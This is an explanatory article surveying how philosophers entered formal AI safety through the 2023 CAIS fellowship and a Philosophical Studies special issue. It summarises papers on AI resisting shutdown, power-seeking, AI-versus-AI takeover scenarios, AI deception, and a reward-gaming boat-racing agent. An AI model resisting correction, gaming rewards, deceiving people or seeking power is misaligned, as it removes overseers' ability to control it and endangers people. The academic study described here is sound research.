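# Fellowships and special journal issues that brought philosophers into formal AI safety, 2022–2026

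## Why AI safety organisations looked for philosophers

Between 2022 and 2026, several organisations paid academic philosophers to work on AI safety, which is research on preventing or reducing harm from AI systems, and philosophy journals published special issues on the subject. The best documented case is a fellowship for philosophers that the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a nonprofit in San Francisco, ran in 2023. One of the fellows, Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini, edited an issue of *Philosophical Studies* on AI safety with CAIS founder Dan Hendrycks.

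Much of what these philosophers wrote belongs to formal AI safety. Researchers in this field model an AI as an agent with preferences and beliefs, then argue or prove from the model what the agent will do, such as whether it would let people switch it off or try to gain power. Philosophers and economists had modelled human choices this way since the first half of the twentieth century, so some philosophers had already learned the tools in their training.

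### The debate before 2022

Until about 2000, most writing on the dangers of advanced AI was speculation. Burden and colleagues (2023), in *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline*, date the start of formal work to the 2000s, when writers began to treat a future AI as a rational agent that maximises expected value. They single out Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence in 2000, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who founded the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford in 2005. Bostrom's best-known example is an AI whose only goal is to make paperclips. Such an AI would have reason to turn the whole Earth into a paperclip factory and to stop anyone who tried to interfere. Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) brought these ideas to a wide public.

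At least one philosopher was involved early, but the field lacked the usual academic process in which specialists referee, criticise and repair each other's arguments. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020), a technical research agenda, described much of the thinking on existential risk from AI (risk to the survival of humanity) as "still informally written" and non-technical. It suggested that this was because the idea had first become popular in science fiction, and because sensational press coverage had put some academics off.

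The debate about coherence is a good example. An agent is coherent if its preferences fit the axioms of expected utility theory. Several writers argued that a very capable AI would have to be coherent, because an incoherent agent ends up choosing things that are worse for it. Katja Grace defended a version of this argument in a blog post replying to the AI researcher Rohin Shah, *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* (2021). She warned at the top that she had not read everything on the topic, even within the community around LessWrong, a forum where much of the debate took place. Elliott Thornley, a philosopher and one of the 2023 fellows, wrote in *There are no coherence theorems* (2023) that the AI safety community had discussed such arguments for about fifteen years, and that authors were often vague about which theorems they meant.

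Early on, few specialists in rational choice were studying AI risk. The Global Priorities Institute, an Oxford research centre with many philosophers on its staff, described AI as a new focus area in *Risks and Opportunities from Artificial Intelligence*, an agenda that dates from 2023 or later. The agenda includes a call for decision-theoretic models of how individual AI systems would behave, and the three examples it cites, by Adam Bales, J. Dmitri Gallow and Thornley, all date from 2023. Critics of the risk arguments had published even less. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) found hardly any scholarly work that made a systematic case against worrying about existential risk from AI, and took the arguments it examined from popular media.

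### Preferences and expected utility

Decision theory starts from preferences. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) builds the theory on one relation, weak preference, written A ≼ B, which means that the agent considers B at least as good as A. The agent strictly prefers B if A ≼ B holds but B ≼ A does not, and is indifferent if both hold. For example, a traveller who prefers Cardiff to Bangkok and Bangkok to Amsterdam has a preference relation over three holidays.

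Preferences are complete if, for any two options, the agent considers one at least as good as the other. This seems a reasonable assumption for the three holidays, but less so for the encyclopedia's example of choosing between two more people learning to read and two more people reaching the age of sixty. Someone may have no preference between these outcomes without thinking them exactly equal. One test is to improve one option slightly, say by giving the new readers better books. If the person thought the options exactly equal, they would now prefer the improved one. If they still have no preference, there is a preferential gap, and their preferences are incomplete.

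Whether a rational agent can have such gaps depends partly on what a preference is. Some economists identify preferences with choices. On that view, preferences are always complete, because an agent facing two options must end up with one of them. Most philosophers think of a preference as a judgment that explains the choice, and many of them deny that rationality requires a judgment on every pair of options. The difference matters for AI because an engineer can observe what a system chooses much more easily than what it judges, if it makes judgments at all.

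Transitivity is the condition that if B is at least as good as A, and C is at least as good as B, then C is at least as good as A. Suppose the traveller's preferences break this condition, and the traveller also strictly prefers Amsterdam to Cardiff. The traveller holds a ticket to Amsterdam, swaps it for one to Bangkok, swaps that for one to Cardiff, and then pays a fee to get the Amsterdam ticket back. The traveller now has the same ticket and less money. Decision theorists call a series of trades like this a money pump.

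Expected utility extends the model to risk. A utility function u gives each outcome a number, and the expected utility of a gamble is the average of those numbers, weighted by probability:

EU = p₁u(x₁) + p₂u(x₂) + … + pₙu(xₙ)

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) includes an example of a lottery with three prizes: a 50% chance of $100, a 30% chance of $300 and a 20% chance of $200. If each dollar is worth one unit of utility, the lottery's expected utility is 50 + 90 + 40 = 180, so an agent that maximises expected utility will choose it over a guaranteed $170.

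Utilities can come from preferences between gambles rather than from money. If Amsterdam has a utility of 0 and Cardiff a utility of 1, and the traveller thinks a holiday in Bangkok is exactly as good as a lottery with a 3/4 chance of Cardiff and a 1/4 chance of Amsterdam, then Bangkok has a utility of 3/4. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern generalised this in 1944, adding two conditions to completeness and transitivity. Continuity requires that when one option ranks between two others, some lottery over the outer two is exactly as good as the middle one. Independence requires that mixing the same third option into two gambles, with the same probability, doesn't change their ranking. For example, a traveller who prefers Cardiff to Bangkok should also prefer a coin toss between Cardiff and staying at home to one between Bangkok and staying at home.

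An agent that meets all four conditions behaves as if it were maximising the expected value of some utility function, whether or not it calculates anything. An agent with a preferential gap breaks the first condition, so the theorem does not apply to it. Several of the papers on shutdown and coherence depend on this point.

### Training by reward

Engineers usually give an AI its preferences through training rather than writing them in by hand. A central method is reinforcement learning, which Bales, D'Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini explain in *Artificial Intelligence: Arguments for Catastrophic Risk* (2024), a survey for philosophers. The system tries a task without the designer specifying how to do it, and receives a reward, a score for how well it did. Training then adjusts the system to score higher, and the cycle repeats many times.

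One system learned a boat-racing game in this way. Its designers rewarded it for points, which seemed a reasonable stand-in for winning. The system learned to steer in circles, collecting points indefinitely instead of finishing the race. The designers had chosen the wrong reward, but a system can also go wrong when the reward suits the training task. Another system learned to collect virtual apples while avoiding monsters, and picked up shields for protection. When researchers moved it to an environment without monsters, it kept collecting shields.

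Decision theory describes trained systems only loosely, although it seems a natural choice because maximising average reward is much like maximising expected utility. Bales and colleagues point out that using a reward in training does not settle whether the finished system has goals of its own, and the argument that AI will seek power depends on the system having them. Burden and colleagues add that humans are the most generally intelligent agents known, yet do not obviously maximise a utility function.

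### The case that CAIS made

The Center for AI Safety (CAIS) advertised its fellowship on a philosophy jobs site in August 2022. In September, Anders Edson, Oliver Zhang and Hendrycks repeated the call on the Effective Altruism Forum, in *Announcing a philosophy fellowship for AI safety* (2022). CAIS wrote that the concepts of AI safety, like those of most young fields, were "still nebulous, imprecise, and ill-defined", and that philosophers were particularly fit to clarify them.

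The Center for AI Safety's *CAIS Philosophy Fellowship 2023* describes the philosopher's work as finding where the existing literature is unclear, breaking the problem down using conceptual analysis and the relevant philosophy, and publishing the result so that technical researchers and decision-makers can reconsider their strategies.

A 2021 paper by Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon in *Ratio* had already illustrated the first two steps. Müller and Cannon reconstructed the argument for existential risk from two premises: that superintelligent AI is possible and would escape human control, and that more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any goal (the orthogonality thesis). They objected that the premises use "intelligence" in different senses. The orthogonality thesis may hold for skill at finding means to an end, they argued, but only a system that can also reflect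 on its goals and revise them would threaten humanity, and such a system might not keep an arbitrary goal. Bales and colleagues reply that many people in history have threatened large parts of humanity without any such reflection. Müller and Cannon's analysis made the point of disagreement clearer but did not settle the dispute. One of the two also posted the argument on LessWrong, in *Is the argument that AI is an xrisk valid*, and asked readers to point out what the paper had missed.

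There was less support for the last step, from clear concepts to better technical work. CAIS named Bostrom, Peter Railton and David Chalmers as philosophers who had helped to develop the field, but Bostrom's influence came largely through an institute and a popular book rather than through journal articles. The Center for AI Safety's job advertisement, *Research Fellow*, also listed six research centres that had expressed interest in philosophers with experience of AI safety, none of which was an AI company. One was Bostrom's institute, and the philosopher Hilary Greaves had directed another, the Global Priorities Institute, so part of this demand came from philosophers.

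The advertisement required no background in AI and let applicants choose any topic. It suggested questions about whose values an AI should follow, how competition might undermine systems averse to power, and how to avoid giving agents an incentive to seek power. It also invited applicants to look for substantial flaws in the existing arguments about existential risk.

### Wei Dai's list

Wei Dai, a computer engineer and long-standing participant in online debates about AI, was among the first to respond to the announcement, and pointed CAIS to an earlier post, *Problems in AI Alignment that philosophers could potentially contribute to* (2019). The post starts from the idea that philosophers may have stayed away from AI alignment because they did not know how many of its problems were philosophical.

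The list is ambitious. It includes how to resolve the standard debates in decision theory, how to share the benefits of advanced AI fairly, how two AIs that want to merge should combine their preferences, and which unstated metaethical assumptions a given safety proposal makes. In 2022 Wei Dai put metaphilosophy first, the study of what philosophy is and what makes philosophical reasoning correct. The practical question was how to build the answer into an AI. Dai feared that AI would speed up other kinds of intellectual progress more than progress in philosophy.

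A commenter on Wei Dai's 2019 post agreed that philosophers could contribute a great deal, but suggested almost entirely different work for them. The commenter's list began with the concepts of agency and goal-directed behaviour, followed by a rigorous statement of the arguments that advanced AI is dangerous, with every assumption marked. Wei Dai found it appealing and useful to define a rational agent by its utility function, and cited the whole of economics in support. The commenter disagreed, thinking that such definitions did not help much in saying when a system counts as an agent and that philosophers could work on this question.

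In 2025 Wei Dai reported knowing of no concrete follow-up to the list, though a few philosophers had found it helpful. Thornley replied that the problems were important but "very intractable". Thornley estimated that understanding any one of them takes close reading of at least ten papers, and that resolving it probably takes a book, which other philosophers will probably not accept. Thornley had considered working on such questions when moving into AI safety, but decided against it. This is one philosopher's account, but it helps explain the incentives. In a few months, a fellow can finish a paper on whether a particular argument is valid, but cannot resolve a problem in metaphilosophy.

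### Earlier contact, and how special issues work

Philosophers and AI researchers had already shared a journal issue in 2021, when the philosophy journal *Synthese* published a collection on decision theory and the future of AI. The collection's editors, Liu, Hartmann and Price, write in *Editorial to "Decision theory and the future of AI"* (2021) that it grew out of a series of conferences in Cambridge (2017), Munich (2018) and Canberra (2019). Some of the papers came from these conferences, and others came from an open call.

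The editors summarise the seven papers in *Decision Theory and the Future of AI* (2021). Two bear directly on the control of advanced systems. Caspar Oesterheld examined an agent that tries to maximise the score an overseer gives it, and showed when the agent's own decision theory determines its behaviour and when the overseer's does. Tom Everitt, Marcus Hutter, Ramana Kumar and Victoria Krakovna studied when a reinforcement learning agent has a reason to tamper with its own reward, and proposed design principles that remove that reason. The other five papers were closer to established topics such as causal models and the nature of intelligence. The collection did more to bring the two communities together than to create a common research programme.

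The *Synthese* collection also came about in the typical way for a special issue. A journal hands an issue to guest editors, specialists from outside its regular staff, who choose a theme and publish a call for papers. According to *Synthese*, the deadline for this collection was March 2018, about three years before publication. The editors send each suitable manuscript to referees, experts who usually do not know who wrote it. The referees recommend acceptance, revision or rejection, and many papers go through more than one round of review. The guest editors then decide, or make a recommendation to the journal's own editors.

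Referees check whether a paper is competent, original and well argued. They do not certify that its conclusion is true, and in philosophy they often recommend papers they disagree with. The guest editors influence the issue mostly by choosing its theme. A special issue on AI safety will draw more papers on the subject than the journal would otherwise receive, so the number of papers alone is weak evidence that the profession has become interested.

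### Three tests

The programmes differ a good deal in size and length, but three questions help to compare them. One is whether philosophers who could choose their own topics worked on those in the CAIS advertisement, those on Wei Dai's list, or the questions about agency and goals that the commenter preferred.

Philosophers could also check whether the arguments for AI safety's conclusions hold up. CAIS had asked for criticism, so a paper that finds a flaw in the case for AI risk counts as a result as much as a design for a safer agent does.

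The remaining test is whether the philosophers continued the work after the funding ended, and whether other researchers built on their results. This test is the hardest to apply because a fellowship attracts people already interested in its subject, and some of them would have written about AI anyway. Without a comparison group, nobody can tell how many.

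## The Center for AI Safety's philosophy fellowship of 2023

The Center for AI Safety (CAIS) invited philosophers to San Francisco to work full time on AI safety. Edson and colleagues announced on 7 September 2022 that the fellowship would run from January to August 2023 and offer a $60,000 grant, student fees and a housing stipend. CAIS had fourteen employees and collaborators, according to its *About Us* page, so a dozen fellows nearly doubled its numbers.

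CAIS invited applications from PhD students and postdocs in philosophy, though it told people who asked that it would also consider undergraduates with substantial research experience. Fellows could work on unrelated projects only in their own time. They seem to have stayed for different lengths of time. CAIS later described a seven-month programme, and Harding, one of the fellows, gives the dates as January to August 2023, but Laskowski's *Curriculum Vitae* (2024) lists a six-month residency from January to June. It also lists $71,664 from CAIS.

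In February 2023, a month after the fellowship began, the grantmaker Open Philanthropy recommended a grant of $1,433,000 to CAIS to support it. Good Ventures' *Center for AI Safety — Philosophy Fellowship and NeurIPS Prizes* (2023) shows that the grant also supported a workshop on adversarial robustness (keeping AI systems reliable when someone is trying to fool them) and prizes for safety competitions at the 2022 meeting of NeurIPS, a large machine learning conference. The fellowship's own cost is therefore unknown. Twelve grants of $60,000 come to $720,000, about half of the total, and twelve payments of the size Laskowski reported come to about $860,000.

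### The fellows

CAIS published a short profile of each fellow (for example, *Frank Hong* and *Harry Lloyd*). The posts and interests below come from these profiles and the fellows' own CVs.

| Fellow | Post in 2023 | Topic during the fellowship |
|---|---|---|
| Mitchell Barrington | PhD student, University of Michigan | Absolute constraints on AI behaviour |
| William D'Alessandro | Postdoc, Munich Center for Mathematical Philosophy | AI safety and moral philosophy |
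| J. Dmitri Gallow | Senior research fellow, Dianoia Institute, Australian Catholic University | Whether different goals lead to the same means |
| Simon Goldstein | Associate professor, Dianoia Institute, Australian Catholic University | Agents built on language models |
| Jacqueline Harding | PhD student, Stanford University | Interpreting the inner workings of AI models |
| Frank Hong | Recent PhD, University of Southern California; incoming postdoc, University of Hong Kong | Whether AI that benefits more than humans should replace them |
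| Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini | Assistant professor, Rutgers University–Newark | AI wellbeing; conflict between AI systems |
| Nicholas Laskowski | Assistant professor, California State University, Long Beach, then University of Maryland | Honest AI |
| Harry Lloyd | PhD student, Yale University | Moral uncertainty |
| Robert Long | Recent PhD, New York University | Possible AI sentience |
| Nathaniel Sharadin | Assistant professor, University of Hong Kong | Regulation; ethics of AI research |
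| Elliott Thornley | Postdoc, University of Oxford | Coherence; AI that accepts correction |

The fellows were more senior than the announcement suggested. Four of the twelve were professors, and Gallow had finished a doctorate in 2014, according to MINT Lab's *J. Dimitri Gallow*. Gallow and Goldstein both came from the Dianoia Institute, a philosophy research centre. The institute was close to being disbanded by November 2023, when Leiter Reports' *Goldstein from Dianoia/ACU to Hong Kong* (2023) reported Goldstein's next appointment.

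Some of the fellows already worked on AI. Long (2023) had been a research fellow at Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute and had written a doctoral thesis with Chalmers as one of three advisors. Harding had co-written a 2018 paper on how language models keep track of grammar. The subject was mostly new to others. Thornley's recent publications, as listed by the University of Oxford, were largely about population ethics, and Laskowski had written mainly on metaethics, the study of what moral claims mean and whether they can be true. These newcomers are the best evidence that the fellowship changed what philosophers worked on, though they must have had some interest beforehand, since they applied.

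### Speakers and public drafts

The Center for AI Safety lists thirteen guest speakers. Although the fellowship was meant to guide technical research, nine of them were philosophers or ethicists, including Peter Railton, Hilary Greaves, Shelly Kagan, L.A. Paul, Lara Buchak and Vincent Müller, whose paper with Cannon had criticised the usual argument for existential risk. The other four were AI researchers: Victoria Krakovna and Rohin Shah from DeepMind, Jacob Steinhardt from Berkeley and David Krueger from Cambridge.

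Halfway through the fellowship, the fellows posted drafts on the Alignment Forum, a website where AI safety researchers discuss their work. The stated purpose of the collection, *CAIS Philosophy Fellowship Midpoint Deliverables*, was to get feedback. In *The Polarity Problem*, Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein especially asked readers to point out related work the draft did not cite.

The practice brought comments much faster than a journal's referee reports would have arrived, and from people who knew the AI safety literature. One reader told D'Alessandro about an earlier paper with a similar argument, and D'Alessandro promised to read it and work it in. But some of these readers admitted knowing little moral philosophy.

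### What the fellows wrote about

CAIS's news list for the fellowship covers February to October 2023 and includes thirteen papers. Seven belong to formal AI safety. Thornley wrote two, one on coherence and one on shutdown. Goldstein wrote two on keeping an AI under human control, one alone and one with Pamela Robinson, who was not a fellow. The other three are Gallow's paper on power-seeking, Barrington's on absolute constraints, and Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein's on conflict between AI systems.

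Four more papers deal mainly with language models and other existing systems, and two with ethics. These groups overlap. One paper on language models, for example, is about agents with beliefs and desires, but it discusses how engineers build them rather than deriving their behaviour from axioms.

The news list also includes five opinion pieces and blog posts and three media appearances. Sharadin argued in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that researchers should not release most AI research to the public, and Harding and Kirk-Giannini wrote in the *Boston Globe* that the present and future of AI were both worrying. The only item on the list about AI welfare is a blog post by Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini, *A Case for AI Wellbeing*.

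The list is incomplete, and its gaps make the fellowship look more formal than it was. At least seven other papers date from the fellowship or soon after:

- Hong, writing as FSH (2023), in *Group Prioritarianism*, posted a draft on whether AI should replace humanity.
- D'Alessandro posted *Safe AI and moral AI*, originally part of a longer paper that also produced the draft on CAIS's list.
- D'Alessandro also co-wrote a paper on language models and biological risks, according to MINT Lab's *William D'Alessandro*.
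- Harding had two papers under review by December 2023, one with Kirk-Giannini on how AI ethics relates to AI safety, and one with Sharadin on the capabilities of machine learning models.
- Laskowski was preparing a draft on why AI should be honest rather than truthful, according to the Center for AI Safety's *Nicholas Laskowski*.
- Long was working on introspection and self-report in language models, according to the Center for AI Safety's *Robert Long*.

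None of these seven seems to be formal, so formal papers make up more than half of CAIS's list but only about a third of all twenty papers.

The fellows' topics followed the CAIS advertisement fairly closely. Fellows wrote on incentives to seek power and on competition between AI systems, and Thornley and Gallow both questioned standard arguments for AI risk. None of the fellows worked on metaphilosophy, the problem Wei Dai had recommended most strongly.

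### Conflict between AI systems

*The Polarity Problem* asks whether the future will belong to one superintelligent AI (a unipolar outcome) or to several (a multipolar outcome). Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein assume that these AIs are all generally intelligent, plan strategically and seek power. They tentatively conclude that humanity would be safer with several. If each new AI has a 10% chance of sharing human values and one defeats all the others, humanity has a 10% chance of a friendly ruler. If many survive instead, about a tenth of them will be friendly, and humans may also be able to join coalitions, as small states do.

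This argument works only if the AIs' values are largely independent of each other. If developers use similar training methods, a flaw in the method could affect every system, and even a large population might contain no friendly AI. One reader of the draft doubted that ten AIs would ever include exactly one friendly system. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein also acknowledge that humans could die as bystanders in a long war between AIs.

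The paper's main contribution is the Lag-Attack-Defense model. Two AIs go through a takeoff of length TT, after which each can act on its own and has the ability to plan an attack or a defence. The second AI begins its takeoff later than the first, by a lag of LT. An attack takes AT to plan and carry out, and a defence takes DT. Counting from the moment the first AI begins its takeoff:

earliest attack = TT + AT

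earliest defence = LT + TT + DT

The first AI wins if its attack comes before the second AI's defence. TT appears on both sides and cancels out, so the outcome is unipolar exactly when

AT < LT + DT

The length of takeoff makes no difference in this simple model. Bostrom had suggested that the shape of takeoff matters, because a leader whose progress speeds up will pull further ahead of its rivals. The model leaves this out, since a completed defence always works in it, however much more capable the attacker is.

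Nobody knows how long any of these stages would take, so Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein show how to use probabilities instead. In their example, someone expects the lag to last months and attacks and defences to take days. This person is 92% confident that either the lag or the defence will take longer than the attack. The first AI wins in all of those cases, so the probability of a unipolar outcome is at least 92%. It may be higher, because the lag and the defence together can take longer than the attack even if neither does alone.

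Different estimates reverse the result. Suppose the lag lasts 15 units of time on average, an attack takes 30 and a defence takes 3, with standard deviations of 3, 3 and 1. The defence is ready 12 units before the attack on average, and the probability of a unipolar outcome falls to about 0.3%. The model shows which quantities matter, but the probability it gives depends almost entirely on the estimates.

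In the simple model, the first AI always attacks. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein then let it choose by expected utility. If p is the probability it gives to winning, it attacks when

p × u(victory) + (1 − p) × u(failed attack) > u(no attack)

For example, suppose victory is worth 100 to the AI and leaving its rival alone is worth 10. If a failed attack is worth 0, the AI will attack whenever p is above 10%. If a failed attack is worth −90, because the rival would retaliate or refuse to trade, the AI will attack only if p is above about 53%.

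Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein expect victory to be so valuable that the first AI will almost always attack unless failure would do it great harm. Attacking is less attractive to an AI that doesn't know whether it is ahead, because it has more reason to defend itself, and to an AI with many rivals, because it has to defeat all of them to rule alone. They therefore recommend making failed attacks more harmful to the attacker, keeping AIs uncertain about their rivals and their own position, and developing software that finds and repairs security flaws automatically. They are more cautious about encouraging more AI projects, which would shorten the lag but also make it harder for humanity to agree not to build such systems, or to detect and disable them.

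The assumption that AIs will not bargain is a weak point. Fighting harms both sides, so two rational rivals could usually both do better by settling. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein reply by citing the political scientist James Fearon, who argues that wars still happen because each side has private information and an incentive to misrepresent it, or because neither can trust the other to keep a deal. They think both problems would arise between AIs, since the leading AI could accept a concession and then attack. A reader suggested that AIs might be able to make agreements they cannot break. In that case several AIs could pursue one joint plan, and a multipolar outcome might differ little from a unipolar one.

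### Rules that an AI may never break

In *Absolutist AI* (2023), Barrington proposed training AI systems with absolute constraints, which forbid certain acts no matter how much good they would do. In Barrington's example, an AI that maximises total welfare might replace humanity with a much larger number of happier beings, but a constrained AI would refuse. Barrington argues that constraints would also make it easier for people to correct an AI or shut it down, and would make training safer by ruling out especially dangerous experiments.

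A strict constraint is incompatible with expected utility theory because it violates the continuity condition. Suppose an AI ranks a large profit above a small profit, and a small profit above killing someone. Continuity requires that some gamble between the large profit and killing someone be exactly as good as the small profit. An AI that treats killing as absolutely forbidden would prefer the small profit to any such gamble, however small the risk of killing someone.

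Almost every action carries a tiny risk of killing someone, so an AI that followed this kind of rule and accepted no risk could hardly do anything. Designers could allow risks below some threshold, but the AI might then take thousands of small risks that add up to a large one. Philosophers have long debated this difficulty. Barrington offers a decision-theoretic model of constraints, intended to improve on earlier ones, and argues that a constrained AI would not behave irrationally even though it does not maximise expected value. In agreement with Thornley's work on coherence, Barrington also rejects the view that such an AI would come under pressure to become a maximiser.

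In *Deontology and safe artificial intelligence*, D'Alessandro was more sceptical about building AI around moral rules. Deontological theories hold that some acts are wrong even if they have better consequences, and many deontologists think the reasons against harming people are much stronger than the reasons for benefiting them. D'Alessandro's fellowship draft applied this to having children. Every new person will suffer some harm, so if harms count for much more than benefits, creating people may be wrong. An AI with this view might look for a painless way to sterilise humanity, or try to persuade political leaders that extinction would be best.

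Barrington and D'Alessandro do not necessarily disagree, because Barrington's constraints could be a short list that engineers choose for safety, whereas D'Alessandro's target is a complete moral theory. In *Safe AI and moral AI*, D'Alessandro treats safety and morality as separate goals and gives priority to avoiding large-scale harm when they conflict. The Global Priorities Institute cited both fellows' 2023 work in its research agenda, under the question of which moral theory, if any, an AI should follow.

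### Language agents, deception and AI welfare

Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini also wrote *Language Agents Reduce the Risk of Existential Catastrophe*, which appeared in the journal *AI & Society* in 2023. They entered the paper in an essay contest on AI run by Open Philanthropy, which also funded their fellowship. The Center for AI Safety's *Simon Goldstein* describes a language agent as having something like beliefs and desires and using a large language model to help it reason towards its goals. People can read and change those beliefs and desires because the agent can store them as ordinary sentences, but this is an advantage only if the sentences control what the agent does.

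Goldstein worked with Peter Park and CAIS staff on *AI Deception: A Survey of Examples, Risks, and Potential Solutions*. The survey defines deception as systematically causing false beliefs, so its evidence comes from how AI systems behave. According to *AISN #28* (2023), the year-end issue of CAIS's newsletter, the survey collects examples of deception by AI, discusses the risks and proposes technical and political remedies. The formal papers, by contrast, do not establish whether any existing system resembles the agents they describe.

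Hong's draft concerned a possible conflict between human survival and AI welfare. Suppose a future AI could get far more wellbeing than a human from the same resources. Total utilitarianism, which adds up everyone's wellbeing, would give everything to the AI. Hong (2024), in *Group prioritarianism*, argues that every existing theory that ranks outcomes only by wellbeing gives the same answer, provided that we ought always to bring about the best outcome. Hong proposes group prioritarianism, which is meant to justify keeping humanity in existence while still ranking outcomes only by wellbeing and requiring us to bring about the best one.

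### How much the fellowship produced

CAIS at first credited the fellows with 18 papers, "soon to be published", on topics that included interpretability and scenarios with several powerful AIs. By the end of 2023, the newsletter gave the total as 21. The 13 papers on the news list and the seven missing from it make 20, so 21 is plausible only if it includes drafts and work in progress. The count also overlaps with CAIS's other output, since the deception survey appears both on the fellowship's news list and among CAIS's own research in the newsletter.

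Far fewer papers had reached a journal by then. The news list includes journals for four of the thirteen: two in *AI & Society*, one in *Inquiry* and one in the *British Journal for the Philosophy of Science*. *Philosophical Studies* later accepted Hong's paper and, for its AI safety issue, D'Alessandro's paper on deontology. Such delays are normal in philosophy, where refereeing often takes many months.

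The papers were also unevenly spread, so few fellows were close to the average of nearly two each. Goldstein wrote or co-wrote five of the thirteen papers on the list, while CAIS's profile of Lloyd mentions none.

According to the newsletter, the fellows also started two books, which it doesn't name. A CAIS textbook is probably not one of them, since the newsletter describes it separately. The fellows arranged three workshops at leading philosophy conferences, and CAIS reports that they received $50,000 for a workshop to bring technical and conceptual researchers together. Sharadin set up another workshop at the University of Hong Kong, planned for March 2024, on how to design benchmarks for AI systems.

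CAIS had told applicants that it would be excited to repeat the programme if the first year went well. The Center for AI Safety's *AI and Society Fellowship* describes a 2026 programme for academics that lasts under three months and recruits mainly from economics, law and international relations.

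## The Philosophical Studies issue on AI safety

On 20 June 2023, while the fellows were still in San Francisco, the Center for AI Safety announced a call for papers for a special issue of *Philosophical Studies* on AI safety. Kirk-Giannini and Hendrycks were the guest editors, and the deadline was 1 November.

Authors had four months to submit, which is a short time to write a philosophy paper, but D'Alessandro, Goldstein and Gallow had posted drafts before the call went out. Thornley posted one a week before the deadline. In *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, a preprint dated 30 June 2023, Levinstein and Herrmann, neither of whom was a fellow, tested ways of reading a language model's beliefs from its internal state.

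The issue came out in 2025 as volume 182, issue 7. Several papers had been online for about a year by then, because the journal posts papers soon after accepting them. The journal accepted D'Alessandro's paper in May 2024, less than seven months after the deadline, and posted it in June. *What Is AI Safety?* (Harding and Kirk-Giannini 2025), which opens the issue, cites papers by D'Alessandro, Thornley, and Ariela Tubert and Justin Tiehen as 2024 publications.

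*Philosophical Studies* ran a separate issue on ethics, political philosophy and AI. The Australian research group MINT Lab announced it in *Normative Theory and AI Special Issue at Philosophical Studies*.

### The 22 papers

Digitale Bibliotheek, the online catalogue of the Dutch national library, lists the contents of the AI safety issue. The table sorts them by topic.

| Topic | Authors | Title, up to the colon | 2023 fellow? |
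|---|---|---|---|
| Rational agency and shutdown | Bales | Will AI avoid exploitation? Artificial general intelligence and expected utility theory | No |
| | Gallow | Instrumental divergence | Yes |
| | Goldstein and Robinson | Shutdown-seeking AI | Yes |
| | Neth | Off-switching not guaranteed | No |
| | Sharadin | Promotionalism, orthogonality, and instrumental convergence | Yes |
| | Thornley | The shutdown problem | Yes |
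| What AI should be aligned to | D’Alessandro | Deontology and safe artificial intelligence | Yes |
| | Gabriel and Keeling | A matter of principle? AI alignment as the fair treatment of claims | No |
| | Lloyd | Disagreement, AI alignment, and bargaining | Yes |
| | Millière | Normative conflicts and shallow AI alignment | No |
| | Tubert and Tiehen | Existentialist risk and value misalignment | No |
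| | Zhi-Xuan, Carroll, Franklin and Ashton | Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment | No |
| Size and kind of risk | Boudry and Friederich | The selfish machine? | No |
| | Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne | AI safety | No |
| | Kasirzadeh | Two types of AI existential risk | No |
| | Thorstad | Against the singularity hypothesis | No |
| Language models and machine learning in use | Levinstein and Herrmann | Still no lie detector for language models | No |
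| | Rudolph, Shech and Tamir | Bias, machine learning, and conceptual engineering | No |
| | Tarsney | Deception and manipulation in generative AI | No |
| AI welfare, or replacing humanity | Hong | Group prioritarianism | Yes |
| | Long, Sebo and Sims | Is there a tension between AI safety and AI welfare? | Yes |
| The field itself | Harding and Kirk-Giannini | What is AI safety? What do we want it to be? | Yes |

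Most of the formal AI safety work is in the first group. Thornley proves theorems about when agents resist shutdown, Goldstein and Robinson propose giving an AI the goal of being shut down, and Neth doubts that an AI would reliably let people switch it off. Bales asks whether advanced AI must maximise expected utility, and Gallow and Sharadin ask whether most goals lead an AI to seek power.

Some of the other papers could fit more than one group. Millière writes about language models, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues criticise expected utility theory, and Lloyd uses bargaining theory. No paper is about metaphilosophy.

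### Fellows as authors and editor

Fellows wrote or co-wrote nine of the 22 papers. Ten of the twelve fellows, all except Barrington and Laskowski, are among the issue's 37 authors. A tenth paper, by Levinstein and Herrmann, has a looser connection to the fellowship. They used CAIS's computers, presented their work there, and thanked Harding and Sharadin for comments.

Four of the fellows' nine papers are about rational agency and shutdown, compared with two of the other thirteen. Fellows wrote none of the papers on the size and kind of risk, which contain most of the issue's scepticism about AI safety's usual assumptions. It seems that the fellowship made the issue more formal and outsiders made it more critical, though these numbers are small.

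Kirk-Giannini was a fellow, a guest editor and a co-author of the opening paper. He had worked alongside contributors to eight of the other papers, and Hendrycks's organisation had paid them all. Guest editors often know their contributors, but few have shared an employer with so many.

The issue appears to have gone through ordinary refereeing. D'Alessandro thanks two referees for many improvements, and several long footnotes address an anonymous referee's objections. The editors also published criticism of their own side. Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich attack an argument by Hendrycks, and Harding and Kirk-Giannini include a definition by Hendrycks among those they consider too narrow. None of this rules out favouritism. Settling that would require knowing the rejection rates for fellows and for everyone else, and who decided on Kirk-Giannini's own paper.

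The thirteen papers without a fellow are better evidence of wider interest within the profession. Their authors include Herman Cappelen and John Hawthorne, who were already known for their work in the philosophy of language and epistemology.

### What counts as AI safety

Harding and Kirk-Giannini defend a broad definition of AI safety, which they call the Safety Conception. Research counts as AI safety if and only if it aims to prevent or reduce harms from developing and using AI. The definition includes research on biased algorithms, privacy and misinformation, as well as on AI that escapes human control. It excludes some ethical questions, such as whether an AI's power over people is legitimate, when they have little to do with harm.

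Researchers often work with narrower conceptions of AI safety. The Catastrophic Conception limits the field to catastrophic harms from future systems. Harding and Kirk-Giannini find it in the Alignment Forum's statement of purpose, and see a similar tendency in a 2021 paper in which Hendrycks and colleagues defined safety research "with emphasis on long-term and long-tail risks". Under the Engineering Conception, AI safety is a branch of safety engineering, which identifies hazards, estimates how likely they are and finds ways to reduce them.

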